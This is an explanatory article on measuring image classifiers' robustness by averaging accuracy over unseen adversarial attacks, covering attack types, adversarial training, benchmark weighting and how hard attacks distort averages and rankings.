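# Average accuracy across unseen attacks as a measure of robustness, and how attack difficulty affects it

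## Robust accuracy and unseen attacks

Average accuracy across unseen attacks measures how well a machine-learning model withstands deliberate tampering of kinds its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers attack the model in several ways, record the share of inputs it still labels correctly under each attack, and take the mean. The mean is harder to interpret than to compute, because it depends on which attacks the researchers included and how strong they made them. Some attacks defeat nearly every model, while others barely affect a decent one. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

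An adversarial attack alters an input so that the model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph and so changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave it. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the result, a "panda" that has become a "gibbon". The method needs the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel value. One step then suffices:

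$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one and θ the model's internal parameters. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever harms the model's prediction more. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. These tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels.

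### Attack types and attack strength

An attack type is a way of altering inputs, and attack strength, ε, limits how far the alteration may go. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two together as a set of permitted images. For an L2 attack of strength 0.5, the attacker may choose any image x′ within L2 distance 0.5 of the original image x.

L2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. A limit on either distance allows some changes that a limit on the other rules out. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values each), here scaled from 0 to 1. An L∞ attack at the common strength of 8/255 can change every number by 0.031, for an L2 distance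 of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. An L2 attack at that limit can change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the L∞ limit permits.

Neither distance matches human sight very well. Nobody notices when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, yet the L2 distance is large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used that observation to build StAdv, an attack that moves each pixel slightly without changing its colour. StAdv minimises the sum of a term for fooling the classifier and a term for how much neighbouring displacements differ, which keeps the warp smooth. It succeeded 99.56% of the time against an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10. The similar Elastic attack, from *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), caps each displacement at ε and then blurs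 the field of displacements to smooth it.

The same researchers introduced a JPEG attack, which converts the image into the frequency coefficients used in JPEG compression, changes each by at most ε, and converts them back to pixels. Changing one coefficient alters a whole patch of pixels.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, or ReColor, an attack that applies a single function to the colour of every pixel. For example, it might turn all the red pixels light red. The attack limits how far any colour can move and requires similar colours to change in similar ways. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger than a pixel-by-pixel change before people notice it.

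A perceptual attack is meant to cover all such changes at once by limiting how different the image looks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure this difference with LPIPS, the distance between the normalised internal activations that a neural network produces for the two images. To check this measure, they showed people pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same. Average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) changes an image to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty for any LPIPS distance beyond ε.

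The units of ε differ between attack types, so two attacks with the same ε are not necessarily equally hard. For example, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar et al., 2023), a benchmark of defences against many attacks, runs both L∞ and StAdv attacks up to ε = 0.1, but ε limits the change in pixel values for L∞ and controls a warp of the image for StAdv.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. For a model h, an attack type A at strength ε, and n test images with correct labels:

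$$\text{acc}(h, A, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[h(A_\varepsilon(x_i, y_i)) = y_i\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. If a model labels nine of ten images correctly before any attack, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then makes it mislabel four of those nine, five correct answers remain, and robust accuracy is 5/10, or 50%. The image that the model mislabeled before the attack still counts in the denominator.

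An attack searches for the worst permitted alteration of each image, but the search can miss it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, and a better search might succeed on some of the five surviving images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found an example of this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A model they had trained against three attack types appeared robust to all of them because its gradients no longer pointed towards its mistakes. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

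### Adversarial training and why it often fails to carry over

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

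S is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings δ back inside S after each one.

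Adversarial training is partly effective. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a much stronger attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, still call adversarial training the leading defence.

But the formula covers only the changes in S. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model against each of four attack types and tested every model on all four. Robust accuracies are in per cent:

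| Trained against | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| L2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| ReColor | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Some robustness carries over to unseen attacks. Training against L∞ attacks greatly improves robustness to recolouring, because a small recolouring changes each pixel only slightly. Training against StAdv gives almost no robustness to other attacks. Transfer is limited partly because a warp that people can hardly see may lie far outside the L∞ or L2 limit used in training, and widening that limit to include all such warps would ruin the model's performance.

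A second reason, which would remain even with perfect training, is that different attacks corrupt different features. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a toy problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and many weak, noisy features, each with a mean of ηy, where η is tiny. An L∞ attacker who may shift every feature by 2η barely changes the strong feature, but moves the mean of every weak one from ηy to −ηy, so that together they point to the wrong label. An L1 attacker, whose changes may add up to at most 2 in total size, can do little by spreading them over the weak features, but can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the L∞ attack but not the L1 attack, and the reverse is true of a model that relies on the weak features. No classifier for this problem can have an average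 error across the two attacks below one half, which is the error of a model that always gives the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are far less tidy, and they measured a milder conflict there. Models trained against several attack types at once usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained against each type alone. Kang and colleagues still found a clear conflict on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where training against strong elastic warps generally raised accuracy against strong warps and lowered it against all four other attack types they tried. Progress since then has been modest, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes limited gains from every approach it reviews, including training on several attack types, new training objectives and larger models.

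### What makes an attack unseen

An unseen attack is one that nobody used to build or train the defence. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls these attacks "unforeseen" and adds that they must leave the true label unchanged to a human. In its example from online advertising, developers train an ad blocker on current ads, and advertisers respond by altering the pixels of their next ads.

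Whether an attack is unseen therefore depends on the defence. StAdv is unseen for the L∞-trained model in the table above, but not for the model in the fourth row. It also depends on the attack's strength. If a model was trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50, then a change of 0.51 is, strictly speaking, unseen.

In their benchmark, Dai and colleagues sort the possibilities by comparing the attacks that can occur at test time with the attacks the defender knows about.

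With full knowledge, the training and test attacks are the same. Tramèr and Boneh use this setting when they train a model on several attack types and test it on the same ones. The average accuracy across these attacks may be informative, but it is not an average across unseen attacks.

With **partial knowledge**, the defender knows some of the test attacks but not others. Dai and colleagues consider this the realistic case for image classification, because a real attacker can use old, published attacks as well as new ones. They put the perceptual adversarial training of Laidlaw and colleagues in this category, which uses LPIPS-bounded attacks in training and is then tested on warps and recolourings.

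In the **no knowledge** case, the defender's and attacker's sets do not overlap. For example, the defender might prepare for invisible changes, but the attacker pastes a conspicuous patch onto the image. Dai and colleagues assign only one defence to this case, Jin and Rinard's, which trains on random perturbations and uses no adversarial examples.

### One number for many attacks

A full test produces many robust accuracies. Dai and colleagues run nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which gives 180 results per model and 2,880 for the 16 models they compare. Even a few results can be hard to turn into a ranking. In the table above, the L∞-trained model is more accurate than the L2-trained one on L∞ attacks (49.0% to 39.5%) but less accurate on L2 attacks (19.2% to 47.8%). Choosing between them requires some way of combining the results.

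The other motive is to predict how well a model will withstand unknown attacks. Deployed systems face what *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) calls "diverse, unknown and evolving types of perturbations". Attacks that do not exist yet cannot be tested, so evaluators have to use a few held-out attacks to represent the rest.

Two summaries are in common use. The plain average is the unweighted mean of the robust accuracies over a set of attacks. Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. Suppose a model faces two attacks on five images:

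| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The plain average is (80 + 40)/2 = 60%. Union accuracy is 20%, since the model gets only the first image right under both attacks. If it had got images 1 and 2 right under attack B instead of 1 and 5, its accuracy against B and the plain average would be unchanged, but union accuracy would double to 40%. The average depends only on how many images the model gets right under each attack, while union accuracy also depends on whether they are the same images. Union accuracy can never exceed the model's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

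Laidlaw and colleagues report both figures. Their average, which they call "unseen mean accuracy", excludes any attack type the model trained against, so the averages for two models in the same table can cover different sets of attacks.

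## Choosing the attacks and taking the plain average

Laidlaw and colleagues report an unseen mean accuracy (the average over attacks not used in training) of 48.5% for their best CIFAR-10 model, which they trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks. The model labelled 28.7% of images correctly under L∞ attacks, 33.3% under L2, 64.5% under StAdv and 67.5% under ReColor, so the mean isn't close to its accuracy against any of the four. The same model would have had a different mean with another list of attacks, or with a smaller ε for one of them.

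Averages of this kind all have the form

$$\text{avg}(h) = \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} w_A \cdot \text{acc}(h, A, \varepsilon_A), \qquad \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} w_A = 1$$

where 𝒜 is the set of attack types, ε_A is the strength of attack A, and w_A is its weight. In the plain average every weight is 1/|𝒜|. The evaluator chooses the types, the strengths and the weights, and also decides which attacks to withhold from whoever builds the defence.

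### Which attack types

There are endless ways to alter an image without changing what it shows, so any list of attacks is a small sample. Laidlaw and colleagues used four types on CIFAR-10 and added JPEG on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The 2023 version of the paper by Kang and colleagues, which has Maximilian Kaufmann as its first author, offers a much wider choice. It presents nineteen attacks outside the Lp family (attacks limited by a distance such as L1, L2 or L∞), eighteen of them new. Eight form the core of a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, whose score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is a plain average:

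$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

Here f is the model and **A** is the set of eight core attacks. The table lists robust accuracy, in per cent, for three versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and for DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images.

| Attack | What it does | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, L∞-trained | ResNet-50, L2-trained | DINOv2 |
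|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | changes compression coefficients | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | warps the image | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 42.6 |
| Wood | overlays a wood-grain pattern | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | shifts colours within horizontal bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | averages colours within blocks | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
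| Snow | adds snowflakes | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | adds striped noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| **UA2** | | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** | **27.7** |

Kang and colleagues conclude that L2 training is a better starting point for unforeseen attacks than the more common L∞ training. On ImageNet, L2 training leads only because of the JPEG attack. The average over the other seven attacks is 10.2% for the L2-trained model and 10.4% for the L∞-trained one. Their CIFAR-10 results also favour L2 training, by 45.8% to 41.5%, but the lead disappears (51.2% to 51.5%) when they train at smaller strengths on a far larger set of generated images.

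Evaluators also tend to pick attacks that work. Kang and colleagues chose their eight partly for effectiveness against models of all sizes. Dai and colleagues left attacks that change an image's overall hue, brightness or contrast out of the MultiRobustBench rankings because ReColor is much stronger. This makes the test demanding, but it probably also makes the average accuracy lower than it would be against a random sample of possible attacks.

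### How strong to make them

The simplest way to set ε is to copy the values in earlier papers, but these vary. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) use ε = 1, while *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.5. An L∞-trained model has 19.2% accuracy against L2 attacks in the 2020 paper and 59.4% in the 2025 one. The networks also differ, but the doubled ε in the 2020 paper is probably the main reason for the gap. In an average over four attacks, that gap alone changes the result by about ten percentage points.

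Laidlaw and colleagues matched attack strengths by visibility for their ImageNet tests. They used about 14,000 answers from their study of whether people notice the changes to set small, medium and large limits for each attack, so that people notice "medium" changes of every type about equally often. Equally visible attacks can still differ in difficulty. Among the attacks not based on LPIPS, L2 attacks did the most damage for how visible they were.

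ImageNet-UA has three strengths per attack, which give a low, a medium and a high UA2. For Elastic, the limits are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Kang and colleagues use the medium score as their main result, and they checked that people can still recognise the images at that strength. Human raters chose the right label for 95.4% of the original images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%. Raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous, so even an excellent classifier might score well below 100% on them.

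Another approach is to tune the attacks' strength to a model. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) adjust ε until most of their attacks leave a particular pretrained CIFAR-10 model with 20% to 60% accuracy. Few accuracies are then close to zero or to clean accuracy, where they would barely distinguish one model from another. But the chosen strengths reflect that one model's weaknesses.

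MultiRobustBench tests attacks at 20 evenly spaced strengths, from 0.125 to 2.5 for L2, rather than at a single strength. The top of the range is still a choice, and raising it would add harder attacks to the average.

At a fixed ε, an attack's difficulty also depends on how thoroughly it searches. All the ImageNet-UA attacks search with PGD. When Kang and colleagues ran PGD on DINOv2 with an L∞ limit of 4/255, the model kept 15.3% accuracy. Attacks from AutoAttack, a standard package of stronger searches, cut that to 0.0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 only fell from 38.9% to 33.8%. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports a similar result, with AutoAttack reducing the large DINOv2 model's accuracy to 1.8%. DINOv2's high UA2 may therefore be partly due to PGD working badly on it.

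### What the weights mean

Kang and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as the expected accuracy when both the image and the attack are chosen at random. On this reading, w_A is the probability that the next attack will be of type A. UA2 gives each of its eight attacks a weight of 1/8, which implies that snowflake attacks are exactly as common as JPEG attacks. Dai and colleagues also describe the weights as how often the attacker uses each attack, and they assume that all 180 of their attacks are equally frequent.

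Equal weights can look like the absence of an assumption, but other weights may give quite different results. Take the 48.5% from Laidlaw and colleagues. If half of all attacks were L∞ attacks and the other three types shared the rest equally, the same model's expected accuracy would be

$$0.5 \times 28.7 + \tfrac{1}{6}(33.3 + 64.5 + 67.5) = 41.9\%$$

Wang and colleagues state their weights and tie them to a scenario. They average over 21 attacks, giving weight 6 to each of the three Lp attacks and weight 1 to each of the 18 others, so the Lp attacks make up half the total. This weighting represents attackers who can control individual pixels precisely. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, they give the extra weight to snow, blur and fog instead, because they have self-driving cars in mind.

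These weights decide which method comes first. On CIFAR-10, a training method called PCGrad averages 52.07%, ahead of the researchers' own method, CAS, at 51.79%. With equal weights, CAS would lead by 51.0% to 50.8%, and the order flips on CIFAR-100 as well. The gaps are about as small as the variation between training runs, so the fair conclusion is that the two are tied. (All 21 attacks were part of the training, so these aren't averages over unseen attacks, but the arithmetic is the same.)

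Modelling an attacker as a random draw is also odd, because a real attacker who can try several attacks will keep the one that works. The expected accuracy suits a system that faces many attackers who each stick to one attack better than it suits a system that faces a single persistent attacker.

### Counting similar attacks twice

Equal weights also depend on what counts as one attack. MultiRobustBench has nine attack types, but several are variations on the same idea. Elastic, for example, is a modified StAdv. Grouping them into families shows how the weight falls:

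| Family | Attack types | Share with equal weight per type | Share with equal weight per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lp | L1, L2, L∞ | 33.3% | 20% |
| JPEG | L1 JPEG, L∞ JPEG | 22.2% | 20% |
| Spatial warps | StAdv, Elastic | 22.2% | 20% |
| Colour | ReColor | 11.1% | 20% |
| Perceptual | LPIPS-bounded | 11.1% | 20% |

A defence gets credit three times for being good against Lp attacks but only once for being good against recolouring. If the benchmark added two more recolouring attacks, recolouring's share of the average would rise from one ninth to three elevenths, although the threat from it might not have changed.

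A plain average gives a method more weight when the list of attacks includes several versions of it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports averages over universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image. Its list includes three versions each of FFF, GD-UAP and L4A, so three methods supply nine entries.

Weighting by family would help, but an attack's name doesn't reliably show which other attacks it resembles. The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues gives results for ten CIFAR-10 models against twelve attacks. Accuracy against StAdv ranges from 0.8% to 42.3%, while accuracy against Elastic, supposedly a close relative, stays between 45.1% and 52.0%. L2 and JPEG attacks look much more like duplicates. The five L2-trained models score 67% to 70% against L2 and 64% to 67% against JPEG, and the five L∞-trained models score lower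 on both. A better test of duplication is whether two attacks' scores rise and fall together across many models. Ten closely related models, tested at one strength per attack, are too few to show whether either pair is duplicated.

### Which attacks to withhold

Laidlaw and colleagues average over a set of attacks that varies from model to model. (The averages they print for models trained on a single attack are also too low. The L2-trained model's three unseen accuracies average 33.6%, not the published 25.3%.)

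MultiRobustBench tests every model on the same set of attacks and publishes the share of that set each model saw in training. That share is 2.76% for a model trained on L2 attacks up to 0.5 and 11.60% for models trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks. Using the same set makes the models' averages comparable, but those averages include seen attacks, which affect the average more when the set is smaller. In the 2025 paper's twelve-attack average, an L2-trained model scores 44.3%, which falls to 41.9% without the L2 attack it trained on.

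Kang and colleagues forbid defenders to use the eight core attacks, so the same set is unseen for everyone. Defenders may tune their methods on the other eleven. One of these, Whirlpool, swirls an image's pixels, and tuning on it could plausibly help against Elastic, a core attack.

An attack can be new to a defence in name but very similar to attacks the defence has already seen. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) gives an example, though it tests a detector that flags attacked images, so its scores measure detection rather than robust accuracy. The researchers trained the detector on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on the rest. After training on FGSM, the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, it averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, most of which are variants of FGSM with more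 steps, momentum or a random start. On the least similar attack, TIPIM, its macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 84.39%, compared with an average of 99.25% on the others.

Perceptual training raises the same question. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 or StAdv attack was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack, LPA. They did not train their model on L2 or StAdv attacks, but they did train it on a faster version of LPA.

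### Why researchers still use the plain average

Plain averages are still used. The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues on updating models as new attacks appear averages accuracy over L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColor and the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks. On CIFAR-10 the strengths are 0.5 for L2, 8/255 for L∞, 0.05 for StAdv, 0.06 for ReColor and the medium level for the other eight. The paper also reports union accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), on a defence that cleans images before classifying them, takes models tuned against L∞ attacks and tests them on L1 attacks at ε = 12 and L2 attacks at ε = 1. It lists the two results separately, and averaging only two numbers would add little. The best CIFAR-10 model gets 65.11% on L1 and 73.57% on L2.

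The plain average is mainly attractive because it is easy to read. It is a percentage of images classified correctly, like clean accuracy, and anyone with the full table can calculate how much each attack contributes. For example, Dai and colleagues found that penalising a model for changing its output when random noise is added to an image raised the twelve-attack average of L2 training from 44.3% to 49.3%. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points against StAdv and 24.6 against ReColor. Divided by twelve, those two gains account for 3.4 of the 5.1 points of improvement (before rounding). A reader who doubts that recolouring attacks matter can remove them and recalculate the average.

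The plain average also takes less work than a normalised one, because the evaluator only has to run each attack on the model being tested. A normalised average also needs reference models trained against each attack. The plain average can be very repeatable too. When Kang and colleagues ran the UA2 attacks on two ResNet-50 models with five random seeds, the standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points.

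Finally, a plain average stays valid when defences improve. If researchers find a better defence against Elastic attacks, an older model's accuracy against them doesn't change, whereas a score that divides by the best known accuracy has to be recalculated. ImageNet-UA used a normalised score in its 2019 version and switched to the plain average in 2023.

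## How attack difficulty distorts the average

Adding a hard attack to the list lowers every model's average. Dai and colleagues raise this objection in an appendix to MultiRobustBench, saying that average accuracy can be "biased by attack difficulty". Their example is the unseen mean accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues.

Suppose a ten-class classifier faces four attacks, and against one of them no model can do better than guess. The best possible accuracy under that attack is about 10%. A defence with a perfect record against the other three attacks would average (3 × 100 + 10)/4 = 77.5%, and a reader who took 100% for the top mark would underrate it. (Union accuracy would suffer even more, since it could not exceed 10%.)

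The objection depends on how a good defence is defined. In the framework of Dai and colleagues, a defence succeeds if the ratio of its error to the smallest error that any model of the permitted kind could achieve is no more than a threshold γ. If a model gets 92% of images wrong under an attack where the best possible error is 90%, the ratio is 1.02, close to the ideal of 1. If it gets 20% wrong where 5% was possible, the ratio is 4. Accuracy ranks these results in the opposite order, at 8% and 80%.

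Someone who wants to forecast how often a deployed system will be right doesn't need to correct the average for attack difficulty. If one attack in four defeats every model, expected accuracy really is low, and there is no bias to remove. Difficulty misleads people when they treat the average as a grade for the defence, or when they compare averages taken over different attacks.

### Level, gap and order

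The choice of attacks can affect a model's average (the level), the difference between two models' averages (the gap), and which model comes out ahead (the order). A hard attack doesn't necessarily affect all three. Here is an invented example, with robust accuracies in per cent:

| | Model P | Model Q | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Attack B | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average of A and B** | **60** | **45** | **15** |
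| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of A, B and C** | **40** | **30** | **10** |
| Attack D | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| **Average of all four** | **32.5** | **37.5** | **−5** |

Attack C defeats both models completely. Adding it takes a third off both averages and a third off P's lead, but P stays ahead. Adding more attacks like C would never put Q ahead. If the list has N attacks and grows by k attacks that bring every model to 0%, then for every model

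$$\text{avg}_{\text{new}} = \frac{N}{N+k}\,\text{avg}_{\text{old}}$$

Multiplying two averages by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

Attack D does change the order, because Q withstands it much better than P. The gap is the mean of the differences on the individual attacks:

$$\text{avg}(P) - \text{avg}(Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{A}\left[\text{acc}(P, A) - \text{acc}(Q, A)\right]$$

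An attack on which the two models tie adds nothing to this sum, whether the attack is very easy or very hard. If attack C had left both models at 95% instead of 0%, the averages would have been 71.7% and 61.7%, and P's lead would still have shrunk to 10 points.

A low average alone is weak evidence against a defence. Laidlaw and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model averages 48.5% accuracy over four attacks. Adding LPA, the perceptual attack, as a fifth would lower the average to 40.8% without changing the model's robustness.

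### Why hard attacks have little influence on the ranking

Few attacks reduce every model's accuracy to exactly 0%. More often, the best models keep an accuracy of a few per cent. Such an attack can change the ranking, but only between models whose average accuracy on the other attacks is nearly equal. If no model scores above 10% on an attack, two models can differ by at most 10 points on it, which contributes at most 2 points to the difference between their averages over five attacks.

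The twelve CIFAR-10 models that Laidlaw and colleagues compare show how much this matters. The last column divides the spread of accuracies by five, which gives the most that each attack could contribute to the gap between two of these models in a five-attack average:

| Attack | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Largest contribution to a gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.0 | 52.5 | 10.5 |
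| L2 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 9.6 |
| StAdv | 0.0 | 64.5 | 12.9 |
| ReColor | 0.4 | 71.0 | 14.1 |
| LPA | 0.0 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

All five attacks have the same weight, but ReColor can change the gap between two models' averages seven times as much as LPA can. This also gives developers more reason to work on ReColor. Raising accuracy against ReColor from 60% to 70% adds two points to the average. A model with zero accuracy against LPA would have to reach 10% to gain the same two points, and none of the twelve models reaches that level.

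An average can rise while resistance to a hard attack gets worse. Dai and colleagues trained a model on LPIPS-bounded attacks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested copies saved along the way. The average generally rose with more training, but the worst result against Elastic attacks fell. Their average was adjusted for difficulty, so adjustment doesn't always prevent this.

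A hard attack can still have a large effect on the difference between two models' averages if one of them stays fairly accurate under it. Kaleidoscope, the ImageNet-UA attack that overlays coloured polygons, leaves five of the ten models in the 2023 table of Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues with less than 3% accuracy. It contributes 0.05 points to the UA2 gap between the L∞-trained and L2-trained ResNet-50s, but 5.7 points to DINOv2's lead over the L2-trained ResNet-50, because DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy.

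A low score can also mean that an attack is unfamiliar to the model, rather than hard for every model. The L2-trained CIFAR-10 model of Laidlaw and colleagues scores 7.8% against StAdv, but a model trained against StAdv scores 53.9%, and one trained against StAdv at double strength scores 76.1%. Against LPA, however, even the two models trained on a faster version of it score only 2.1% and 9.8%. An average over unseen attacks is supposed to detect failures like the StAdv result. The objection that a low score reflects the attack's difficulty applies much more to LPA. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of the best achievable accuracy against each attack.

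Dai and colleagues call Elastic and StAdv generally the most challenging attacks in their benchmark, based on how defences compare with models trained on each attack. Against Elastic, the best of their 16 defences averages only 38.48% of the accuracy of models trained on that attack. The best against StAdv averages 50.35%. Despite doing best against these attacks, the two defences rank only seventh and sixth overall, respectively.

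### The same attack at different strengths

An attack's difficulty depends on its strength, so the same type of attack can support opposite conclusions about a model. In the 2019 version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against L2 attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then tested it on L2 attacks and Elastic attacks, which warp the image, at increasing strengths. The model seemed to resist weak Elastic attacks well but failed against strong ones, so testing only the weak ones would have wrongly suggested that its robustness to L2 attacks carried over to Elastic attacks.

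Despite this failure, models can withstand strong warps. Those trained against Elastic kept 75.6% accuracy at ε = 4 and 57.0% at ε = 8.

When attacks are weak, average accuracy is misleading because it mostly reflects clean accuracy. Changing the attack strength can therefore change which of two models scores higher, even when the attack types stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the L2-trained model of Laidlaw and colleagues has 85.0% clean accuracy, and their best perceptually trained model has 71.6%. If every attack were weak enough, the L2-trained model's average would be about 13 points higher, whichever attacks were included. At the strengths they used, the perceptually trained model has the higher average, so the order must switch at some strength in between.

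Strength also explains much of LPA's dominance. On the ImageNet subset, LPA succeeded against a perceptually trained model 76.5% of the time at ε = 0.25, 98.4% at 0.5 and 100.0% at 1. The main results use ε = 0.5, which leaves almost no room for models to differ, whereas LPA at 0.25 would have left some room and still been a hard attack.

The network used to measure LPIPS distance matters at least as much. Laidlaw and colleagues normally use AlexNet, an older image classifier, because its distances matched human judgements best. One perceptually trained ResNet-50 kept only 2.4% accuracy when LPA used AlexNet, but 53.8% when LPA measured distance with the attacked model itself. They halved ε for the test with the attacked model because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. This was meant to make the two limits roughly comparable.

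### Recalculating a published comparison

LPA's difficulty affects the main comparison in the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, they report an unseen mean accuracy of 25.3% for the L2-trained model and 48.5% for the best perceptually trained one. These averages cover different attacks, because each omits the attacks its model was trained on, so the near doubling may not reflect robustness alone.

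The L2-trained model's average leaves out L2 and includes LPA, against which the model scores 0.3%. The perceptually trained model's average leaves out LPA and includes L2. This explains why the published 25.3% is lower than the 33.6% that the L2-trained model averages over L∞, StAdv and ReColor. The lower figure has LPA as a fourth attack. (It does not include PPGD, the other perceptual attack in the paper's tables.)

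A fairer comparison uses only the attacks that neither model trained on. The last row below is recalculated from the published accuracies and does not appear in the paper. All figures are percentages. The perceptually trained model shown for each dataset is the one with the highest published unseen mean.

| | CIFAR-10, L2-trained | CIFAR-10, perceptually trained | ImageNet subset, L2-trained | ImageNet subset, perceptually trained |
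|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 39.5 | 28.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| L2 | 47.8 | 33.3 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | not tested | not tested | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| StAdv | 7.8 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| ReColor | 53.5 | 67.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| LPA | 0.3 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| **Published unseen mean** | **25.3** | **48.5** | **31.5** | **46.4** |
| **Mean without L2 and LPA** | **33.6** | **53.6** | **39.2** | **48.6** |

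Perceptual training still does better on both datasets, but its lead falls from 23.2 points to 20.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 14.9 to 9.4 on the ImageNet subset. Its relative advantage on CIFAR-10 falls from 92% to 59%.

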